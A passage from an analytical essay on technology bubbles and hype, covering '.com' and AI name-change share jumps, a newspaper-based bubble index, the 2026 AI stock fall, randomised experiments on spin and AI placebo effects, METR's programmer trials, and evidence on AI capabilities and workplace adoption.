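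### Reading old newspapers with hindsight

Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if it came with many novice investors and an identifiable story, so part of the link between novices, stories and bubbles is true by definition. The more informative test is whether novices and stories also predict booms and busts in prices, which Goldfarb and Kirsch measured separately.

They also knew how each technology had turned out when they read the old newspapers. A historian who knows that aviation shares boomed will look for the event that started the boom and soon find Lindbergh's flight. A historian reading about polyester has no boom to explain and may not look as hard for such an event, although polyester must have had some favorable headlines too.

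Some of their evidence is less open to this problem. To judge when novices could enter the market, they calculated how many months an average worker had to work to buy an average share on the New York Stock Exchange. They fixed their framework before applying it to the thirty recent technologies, although they knew about the dot-com crash. They also discuss technologies that should have produced bubbles according to the theory but didn't. They would probably have found fewer of these if they had unconsciously adjusted their judgements to fit the results.

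*New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), a press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business at the authors' university, claimed more than the book does. It said the four conditions helped to separate speculation from reasonable risk "in every instance".

In a better test, readers would score the stories in newspaper articles without knowing which technology they were judging. An assistant could remove the names, leave out articles published after a fixed date and hide the later prices. If the scores no longer predicted which prices would boom, hindsight would explain much of the original finding.

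### The price of ".com"

Name changes allow a cleaner test of what investors were buying, because a company can change its name in a day without changing its business. Economists measure the effect with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market. If the shares usually move one and a half times as much as the market, and the market rises 2% on the day of an announcement, the shares should rise 3%. If they rise 12%, the other 9 percentage points are the abnormal return. Economists add up the abnormal returns over several days and average the totals across companies, so that unrelated good and bad news mostly cancels out.

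Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that adopted internet names in 1998 and 1999. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001) reports abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement of the new name. Companies with little or no internet business gained about as much as those that did most of their business online. The gains did not fade in the following months, though the study ended before the crash.

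Companies that already worked online and companies that didn't had similar gains after adding ".com" to their names, which suggests that investors were paying mostly for the label. If investors had been paying for news that a company was about to move its business online, companies already online should have gained less, because investors would have learned little from the new name. Companies also choose when to rename themselves, and may do so when their shares are already rising for other reasons.

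Investors also rewarded companies for dropping ".com" from their names after the crash. Cooper and several colleagues reported in 2005 that companies that did so had abnormal returns of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. It is hard to see how adding ".com" and removing it could both have made a business so much more valuable.

### From iced tea to AI

In December 2017, as the price of Bitcoin neared its peak, the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea announced it would change its name to Long Blockchain. Its shares closed at nearly three times their previous price. The company never got a blockchain business working. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, 2019) studied a larger group of American companies that mentioned blockchain in their official announcements. Investors reacted strongly even when a company had only vague plans, but much of the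 gain disappeared within about a month. This differs from the lasting gains in the ".com" study, perhaps because Bitcoin fell soon afterwards.

The same thing has happened with AI. BuzzFeed's shares more than doubled in a day in January 2023, after the company said it would use OpenAI's technology to help make quizzes and other content. In April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced it would rent out computing power for AI under the name NewBird AI, and its shares rose more than 500% in a day. These companies made the news because their shares jumped, so we can't use them to estimate the average effect of adding AI to a company's name or plans.

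Some companies go further and exaggerate their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. Presto Automation sold restaurants a system that took orders at drive-through windows. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the company had misled investors by claiming that the system removed the need for human order-takers. In fact, people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

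The commission could act because Presto had misstated an actual result. Forecasts are much harder to challenge. In investor lawsuits, American law generally protects a listed company's forecasts if the company adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. This helps explain documents like Celera's press release of 2000, which put a bold story above a list of risks. A company that predicts its software will replace every order-taker by 2030 runs less legal risk than one that exaggerates how many it has already replaced.

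### A newspaper's worth of warnings

In November 2026, three finance researchers, Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge, presented a bubble index built from 170 years of The Economist. A language model went through about 796,000 articles, picked out about 468,000 that discussed financial markets in some depth, and scored each on several signs of a bubble, including how strongly the article told a speculative story (Wilkins, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, 2026). The researchers compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026).

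Over 170 years, press articles implied on average about a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, and never less than 12%, according to a Financial Times article quoted in Roush's *Business journalists and bubbles* (2026). The actual frequency is 5.7%, according to *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Even in the month with the lowest figure, the articles implied more than twice the actual average risk.

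Warnings that are always too strong can still be useful if they grow stronger before a crash. Techkoll reports that the index was higher in a randomly chosen month from a known bubble than in a randomly chosen ordinary month 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the dot-com bubble, it was higher 94% of the time. Wilkins describes the 94% as the index's estimate of the probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash, but this is probably a mix-up, since Sputnik puts that estimate at 92% at the market's peak.

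For September 2026, one of the researchers' three statistical models gave a 97% chance of an AI bubble, while the other two gave about 40%. All three used the same scores but weighted them differently. Sputnik identifies the first as a dynamic factor model, which treats many measures as signs of one hidden factor and estimates how that factor changes over time. If most of the scores rise together, this kind of model can give a very high probability.

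The percentages understate the difference between the models. A 97% chance of a bubble is odds of about 32 to 1 in favour, while a 40% chance is odds of 3 to 2 against. If both models started from the same odds, the evidence multiplied those odds by a figure nearly 50 times larger in the first model than in the second.

A rough calculation shows how high the index must be to justify each figure. Suppose that one month in ten belongs to a bubble and that the index follows a bell curve of the same width in bubble and ordinary months. At the index's overall accuracy of 74%, a 40% chance of a bubble requires a reading 2.4 standard deviations above the ordinary average, which is unusual but possible. A 97% chance requires 6.7, which almost never happens. If the index is as accurate as it was for the dot-com bubble, 97% requires only 3.7, and such readings would be fairly common in a bubble. So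 the higher figure is believable mainly if the AI boom looks as much like a bubble in print as the dot-com boom did. A model that combined several months could also reach 97% with less extreme readings.

The scored articles date from 1843 to 2013, but Sputnik reports that the researchers projected the index to September 2026. The index's record up to 2013 is therefore not direct evidence of how well the projection works.

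Hindsight is also a problem. Language models are usually trained on many accounts of the crash of 2000, so they may rate an article from 1999 as more ominous than a reader at the time would have. This would make the index seem more accurate for old bubbles than it will be for new ones. Researchers could check for this by using a model trained only on text written before each article.

The 97% figure is the chance of a bubble, and *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out that none of the three figures measures the chance of an imminent crash. London Business School's own article was titled *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), and its summary gave only the 97% figure.

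Using the index cut the error in predictions of the Nasdaq's return over the following year by 11%, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫*, 2026). This modest improvement is far from enough for investors to know when to sell.

### The fall of late 2026

AI shares had already fallen by the time newspapers reported on the researchers' index. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, set a record in October 2026. On 5 November it dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below that record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Chipmakers' shares did worse, with the main chip index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, as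 Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026).

*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the November drop to investors' worries that AI companies might not be able to keep financing their plans, that the spending might not pay off, and that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow data centre construction.

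Explanations like these are always a little uncertain, because journalists have to find a reason for the fall on the day it happens. An event study could test the third one. If the election caused much of the fall, shares in companies planning data centres in the United States should have dropped more than shares in similar companies building elsewhere.

The fall persuaded some doubters that there had been a bubble. Owen Lamont, a well-known finance scholar who had not previously believed in an AI bubble, raised his estimate of the chance that American shares were in one to 70%, CFi.CN reports. Others had expected trouble earlier. Some Wall Street analysts thought the long rise was ending in September, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*

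So far the fall is small compared with the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq lost 77% of its value between March 2000 and September 2002. Adjusted for inflation, the index did not recover until January 2018.

AI clearly meets at least two of the four conditions, because investors are uncertain about which companies will profit, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gave them a shared story. Pure plays are scarcer than in 2000, because several of the biggest spenders, such as Amazon and Meta, also have large businesses that don't depend on AI. But Nvidia comes close, with about 93% of its revenue from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

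The evidence about novices is harder to interpret. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 62% of Americans reported owning shares. This tells us how many people could lose money, but not whether new and inexperienced buyers are rushing in, which is what Goldfarb and Kirsch's theory concerns. Many shareholders never chose to invest in AI but own a lot of it through funds that follow the whole market. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* calculates that ten companies benefiting from enthusiasm for AI accounted for 55% of a $21 trillion rise in the value of American shares after ChatGPT appeared.

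### When the shares fall but the technology works

A share of the Radio Corporation of America cost $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Families kept buying radios and listening to them, but the company's shares didn't recover until the 1960s, and by then it earned most of its money from television. Amazon also lost more than 90% of its market value after the dot-com peak, but it later became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

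A share price depends both on how well a technology works and on how much of its value the makers can keep. Suppose an AI service is worth 1,000 a year to its users, and investors expect its providers to keep 200 of that as profit. If competition then halves their prices, profits might fall to 100 and the shares would lose half their value. The service would be as good as before, and its users would be better off. EconoFact calls this a profitability bust and contrasts it with booms that end because something better comes along, as the canal boom did when railways arrived.

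The three worries Reuters reported are about money or construction, not about AI systems being less capable than people thought. By late November 2026 Nvidia's shares had fallen about 48% from their peak, CFi.CN reports, yet its quarterly revenue was double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua. This looks a little like Pástor and Veronesi's rational boom, in which prices can fall while expected profits are still rising. But Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers' spending, so if those customers are building too much, its sales will stay strong until they cut back.

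Test results and the number of people who keep using a technology are better evidence of whether it has failed than its backers' share prices. A rising share price is no substitute for that evidence, as Long Blockchain's shareholders discovered.

### What overbuilding leaves behind

Investors who build too much may leave something useful for others. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed at the time. Global Crossing, which had spent billions on a worldwide network, went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the company at about $400 million.

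A cheap sale like this lowers what the network has to earn. An owner who spent 100 on it and wants a return of 10% a year must make 10 a year after running costs. A buyer who paid 5 needs only 0.5, and can charge customers much less. The first investors have in effect paid for part of those customers' internet connections. In *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive* (2026), Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang distinguish constructive bubbles from destructive ones and argue that some may help long-term growth. Caballero makes a similar case with a model of a boom that ends with the equipment still in place.

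Leftover infrastructure is more useful the longer it lasts. Fibre can sit unused in the ground for years, and new equipment at each end will let it carry more data than its builders planned. AI chips become outdated much faster. If new chips do twice as much work for the same electricity every two years, a chip left idle for six years will compete with chips that are eight times as efficient, and it may not be worth switching on. The buildings, cooling systems and power connections should last longer, but they are useful only if somebody wants computing power there.

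A bubble can also hold back an industry after it bursts. Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that the collapse of London's lighting companies set back the whole British electrical industry. Encouraged by the gas companies, Parliament passed a law that slowed the spread of electric lighting, and British engineers lost years of practice with the technology. The gas companies would presumably have opposed electric light anyway, so the crash doesn't fully explain the delay. But London, which had attracted far more speculative money than Cleveland, still lacked electric light well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it.

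## Experiments on readers, investors and users

Companies that added ".com" to their names rose in value, but they chose when to do it. Scientists who use more promotional words win more grants, but their ideas may also be better. Random assignment removes this doubt about what caused the result. If researchers randomly decide who reads an enthusiastic version of a story and who reads a sober one, the two groups will on average be alike in everything else, including things nobody measured. Any difference in what they believe afterwards comes from the wording or from chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance would produce. Researchers can randomise press releases, product labels and programming tasks in the same way.

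### Do cautious press releases lose coverage?

The usual explanation for exaggerated press releases is that journalists would ignore cautious ones. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 312 releases from nine British press offices. Shortly before each release went out, the researchers suggested randomly chosen changes, which the press office could refuse. One was to match the claims to the evidence, for example by writing that wine "may increase" cancer risk when the study had only observed a link. Another was to add a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases got both suggestions, and those in a control group were only offered a synonym for a word. The researchers then tracked 2,257 news stories.

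News coverage did not clearly fall. Of the releases assigned better-matched claims, 55% led to at least one news story, the same share as the rest. The figures were 53% for releases assigned a sentence about cause and 56% for the others, a gap that chance could easily explain.

The trial was a weak test, however, because the control releases were cautious too. In the groups offered better-matched wording, 91% of the main claims fitted the evidence, compared with 82% in the other groups. Even if matching a claim to the evidence cut a release's chance of coverage by 20 percentage points, this 9-point difference would have produced an expected gap in coverage of only 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 points, far too small to detect.

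The sentence about cause allows a slightly better test, because 40% of the releases in the groups offered one contained it, compared with 17% of the others. If the 3-point gap in coverage was real, including the sentence lowered a release's chance of coverage by about 3 ÷ 0.23 = 13 percentage points. But when Adams and colleagues ignored the random groups and compared releases by what they contained, 66% of those with the sentence got coverage, compared with 52% of those without it. Press officers may have been more willing to add it to releases about strong studies, which journalists would have covered anyway. A press officer can conclude that caution doesn't ruin a release's chance of coverage, though it may still reduce it.

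The trial is more informative about whether journalists repeat the caveats in press releases. When a release explained whether the study could show cause and effect, about 20% of news stories did too, compared with under 1% when it didn't. This comparison isn't randomised either, but journalists so rarely added the explanation themselves that the releases probably account for most of the difference.

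### What spin does to readers

In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) studied how the news affects its readers. They recruited 900 members of Inspire, an American online community for patients and carers, and gave each one a news story about a drug. Half read a published story with spin, which made the drug look more effective or safer than the study had shown. The others read a version the researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. All then rated how likely the drug was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10.

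| What the story reported | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial in patients, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial in patients | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These are large effects, between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of a standard deviation. But besides removing spin, Boutron and colleagues added warnings, such as that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. The trials therefore compare enthusiastic stories with explicitly cautious ones, and a plain story with neither enthusiasm nor warnings would probably have produced a smaller difference.

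Even the cautious stories about animal and laboratory studies got an average rating of 5.8, which looks very high compared with an approval rate of 1%. But readers may not have treated the scale as a percentage, or they may have been judging how much the drug would help if it reached patients.

Spin also influences experts. In an earlier experiment by Boutron's group, summarised in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, cancer researchers read abstracts of clinical trials with or without spin. Spin raised their rating of the treatment by 0.71 points, less than half the effect on Inspire's members. The two experiments used different texts, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. The researchers were also keener to read the full papers when the abstracts had spin, by 0.77 points, even though they thought those trials were somewhat less rigorous.

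### Irrelevant science and the label "AI"

Technical detail can make an explanation more convincing even if it explains nothing. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or circular explanation. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that some explanations also contained neuroscience jargon irrelevant to their logic. One of the findings was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. Explaining this by saying that people are bad at judging what others know is circular. Adding that brain scans show the frontal lobes at work does not help, because nobody doubted that the brain was involved.

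On a scale from −3 to +3, 81 people with no training in neuroscience rated circular explanations −0.73 on average without neuroscience jargon and +0.16 with it. Their average rating of good explanations hardly changed, from +0.86 to +0.90. The jargon also swayed students taking a neuroscience course, but not experts.

People also tend to prefer longer explanations, so irrelevant neuroscience might make an explanation more appealing just by adding words. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested competing reasons for the effect in 2015, in four experiments with 385 students. Irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing than irrelevant material from social science or other hard sciences did. Adding pictures of the brain to the text did not increase the effect. An earlier study had found that such pictures made scientific arguments more persuasive, but two reviews and several later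 experiments failed to confirm this, according to *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*.

The text doesn't always have an effect either. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), undergraduates gave their highest ratings to good explanations without any neuroscience. The exercise was meant to make students aware of the problem, and a class on how to judge explanations may already have made them wary.

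In several experiments, the label "AI" made something less attractive, which is the opposite of what we would expect if technical words impress people. Mesut Cicek and colleagues reported in 2024 that American adults were less willing to buy a product when its description mentioned artificial intelligence, especially if a fault could be costly or dangerous. The label lowered their trust in the product. *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Ragot and colleagues in which people gave art lower ratings if its label attributed it to an AI instead of a person.

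These findings are compatible with the jump in Allbirds' shares, because an investor may care less than a shopper about whether a product is good and more about what other investors will pay for the company. Someone who would never buy an "AI-powered" television could still buy shares in its maker, expecting the label to excite other investors.

An experiment could test whether investors invest because they believe in the technology or because they expect others to pay more for it. Researchers would give people real money to invest in a company, describe it with or without the word "AI", and ask them what they think it is worth and what they think others would pay. If the label raised only the second figure, its appeal would come from what investors expect of each other.

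### Help from an AI that did not exist

Medical researchers give some patients a dummy pill because people who expect a treatment to work often feel better whatever is in it. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran an equivalent test with software, asking 369 people to solve word puzzles online. They told a third that an AI would watch them through their webcams and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty, and another third that the system would respond to their mistakes. The rest expected no help. Nobody actually got any help, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone.

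People who believed they had help expected to do better, but their error rates did not differ significantly from the others'. In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the imaginary webcam system. They rated their performance higher with it, but their error rates again did not differ significantly. Across the experiments, people with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but the expectations may not have helped them, since people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect to do well.

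Kloft and colleagues tried to make people pessimistic about an AI system. The 64 participants in their analysis had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let the AI adjust the pace to their stress. The researchers told about half of them that the system had improved people's performance, and the rest that it was unreliable, made performance worse and raised stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI than without it. An online study of 95 people confirmed that the negative description didn't lower expectations.

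The participants in this experiment also actually performed better on average when they thought the AI was on. The raw difference is weak evidence, but a statistical model of their answers and reaction times suggested that they were taking in information faster. They may have been trying harder. If so, users' enthusiasm can make a new system look more effective than it is, even in an objective test.

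Suppose a company asks customers whether its new AI assistant has helped them, and compares their answers with those of customers who have no assistant. An assistant that does nothing could still get good results. Studies can avoid this problem by comparing the real system with a sham one, as drug trials do. Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and found only four studies that had done so, although their search would have missed any that didn't use the word "placebo".

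### Programmers with and without AI

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, began a trial in August 2025 to time programmers working with and without AI. The 57 experienced programmers, who maintain open-source software, listed more than 800 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Ten of the programmers had taken part in METR's first trial earlier that year.

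| Programmers | Period | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |

The newer figures suggest a modest gain, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

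Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9.5 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 80, or by a third. If the programmer keeps the last two out of the trial, the measured saving will be 5%.

The programmers may have known which tasks AI would speed up most when they chose what to hold back. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted it would shorten substantially. If their predictions were also accurate for the tasks they never submitted, the trial missed the best uses of AI.

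METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. That is a large improvement from one model to another, though on a single task. The pilot didn't compare either group with people working without AI, but its result suggests that a trial from early 2025 is not a safe basis for judging today's tools.

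That first trial is still useful as evidence about beliefs. The 16 programmers did 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well. They expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, but it took 19% longer when they could use AI. At those rates, a job that takes 100 hours without AI would take 119 with it, rather than the expected 76. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. Afterwards, the programmers still thought that AI had saved them 20%. Fortune reported that the result surprised the researchers too.

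People do not always overrate these tools. In another trial, programmers hired through the freelance site Upwork had to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster. They guessed that it had made them about 35% more productive. The confidence interval for the real gain runs from 21% to 89%, so their guess may have been close, and they did not imagine the benefit. The job was small and didn't require them to fit new code into a large program they already knew.

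Trials inside companies have also had conflicting results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites field experiments that found no significant change in the number of code changes programmers completed, and another that found a significant increase. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig (2026) reviewed the wider research and counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five of them. Reported effects were often positive, but more so in studies of programmers' perceptions than in objective measurements.

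### Why experience may not correct an expectation

The programmers in METR's first trial had used AI on their own work and timed themselves, yet they thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. One reason is that they did each task only once. A programmer who finishes a task in three hours with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without it, and someone who expects AI to help will probably imagine a longer time.

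Measuring how AI affects a programmer's speed requires many tasks, because some take much longer than others. Suppose about two-thirds of a programmer's tasks take between half and twice the typical time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% slowdown at the usual significance level, the programmer would need to time about 250 tasks with AI and 250 without, deciding at random which tasks use AI. Hardly anyone does this. People usually use AI for the tasks that suit it, so those tasks would have gone faster than the rest even without AI.

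Programmers may also mistake less effort for less time, since checking and correcting AI-generated code could be less tiring than writing it themselves. They often do something else while newer systems work alone for long stretches, and some told METR that they no longer knew how to record their hours.

AI can also speed up work more than it increases the work's value. For example, a researcher can use AI to build an elaborate display of their data in an hour instead of a week, but might never have spent a week on it without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked.

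Those answers may still be too high. METR reviewed seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. It could examine published work by two of them, and concluded that both were overstating the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have learned to discount their impressions or overreacted to one study. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

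Experience corrects expectations better when the result is quick, clear and easy to compare. The New Mexico growers who gave up hybrid corn could taste it beside the old kind. An employer who buys an AI tool for everyone at once has no such comparison. Giving the tool to a random half of the teams for three months would provide one, though the other half would have to wait.

### From one story to years of headlines

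Boutron's participants read one story and answered immediately, while people who followed fuel cells or nanotechnology in the press saw enthusiastic coverage for years. Repetition might strengthen the effect of spin, or readers might learn to discount it, as some people with Parkinson's disease seem to have done after hearing about breakthroughs that then disappeared. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to receive either enthusiastic or sober news about one field for a year, then measuring what they believe.

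Beliefs also may not lead to action. Boutron and colleagues couldn't measure whether anyone would have asked a doctor for the drug. They do mention patients with the nerve disease ALS who quickly began taking lithium after an early study suggested that it slowed the disease, although later research found no benefit. Patients with few other options will clearly act on weak evidence, but many of the ALS patients might have tried lithium however cautiously journalists had described it.

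People's answers would be more reliable if real money were at stake. In METR's survey, the median worker said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but no one had to give up anything. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that people will lose access for a month, so that they have a reason to think about their answer.

Trials of single press releases also can't show what would happen if all press offices exaggerated less. As with grants, exaggeration may mostly move coverage from one university to another, so caution could reduce a single university's coverage much more than it would reduce science coverage as a whole. Press offices could test this by agreeing to tone down all their releases in randomly chosen weeks and counting the science stories that appeared.

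## AI since 2022: attention set against results

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Whether AI's results justify this much attention depends on which results one considers. Its abilities have grown faster than many forecasters expected. Many people use it at work, though mostly lightly, and few companies can show much profit from it.

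### What AI systems can do

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., October 2025) tested AI agents, programs that carry out many steps without supervision, on 240 freelance projects such as architectural designs, video games and data analyses. Professionals had already completed the projects, typically in 11.5 hours and for $200. The agents received the same briefs and files, and trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

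Claude Fable 5.2 had the best published score in November 2026, 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That is about 95 of the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for scoring, up from about 6. More than half of the increase came with Fable 5.2, since the previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

These scores do not mean that AI can do 41% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to a client or whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. The scores also count a $10,000 project the same as a $50 one. The projects together were worth about $144,000, but half cost $200 or less. If Fable 5.2's 95 successes were all in the cheaper half, they would be worth at most $19,000, or 13% of the total.

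On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 were roughly 9% of the total.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it.

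Nobody has yet explained the proof in a way people can follow. Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

The headlines simplified who did what. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited AI, while Williams's title credited the mathematician. Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes both contributions.

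The proof deserved its headlines, but Romero's prediction that it will change everything needs more support. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. No program can check a building design or a marketing plan in the same way. It would be the first-step fallacy to conclude from mathematics alone that AI will soon master such work. The Remote Labor Index is useful evidence because people have to judge its projects, and scores on those rose steeply too.

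### How many people use it at work

By December 2026, 25.0% of American business establishments used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's article. Lichtenberg adds that "another 28.2%" expect to use it within six months, which would bring the total above half.

That is almost certainly a misreading. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) reported in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it six months later. Lichtenberg puts actual use 2.3 points above what businesses had predicted, so the prediction must have been 22.7%. That matches the bureau's 20% to 23% range only if the predictions included businesses that already used AI. The 28.2% should therefore include them too, which would make the expected increase about 3 points.

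The growth since 2024 is also easy to overstate because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether businesses used AI in producing goods or services, and the share that did rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag's article for the Economic Innovation Group. The new question asks about use in any business function, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share at about 18% at the end of 2025. Most of the near doubling between September and the end of the year came from the change in the question.

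A survey of businesses also counts a café with three staff as heavily as a bank with 30,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. Most of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer parts of the business, such as sales or IT. Some people also use AI at work although their employer has not formally adopted it.

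Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% a few times a week and 16% daily. In May, 65% of employees at organisations with AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort.

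A small group of workers gets most of the time savings from AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). More than half of the workers among them did not use AI even once a month. The 9% of workers who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. An average would hide the difference between the people whose jobs have changed a great deal and the majority whose jobs have not.

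These are people's own estimates of the time they saved, and METR's first trial of programmers gives some reason to distrust such estimates. Even if they are accurate, an employer gains only if workers use the saved hours for something valuable.

### What companies have gained

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people at companies and other organisations in May and June. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as in 2025, although more organisations were using AI widely.

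The proportion of respondents who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant also stayed at about 6%, so there is little sign that the successful companies' gains were growing. The flat share reporting any profit from AI could not show this by itself, because a company that got 1% of its profit from AI in 2025 and 4% in 2026 counts once each year.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

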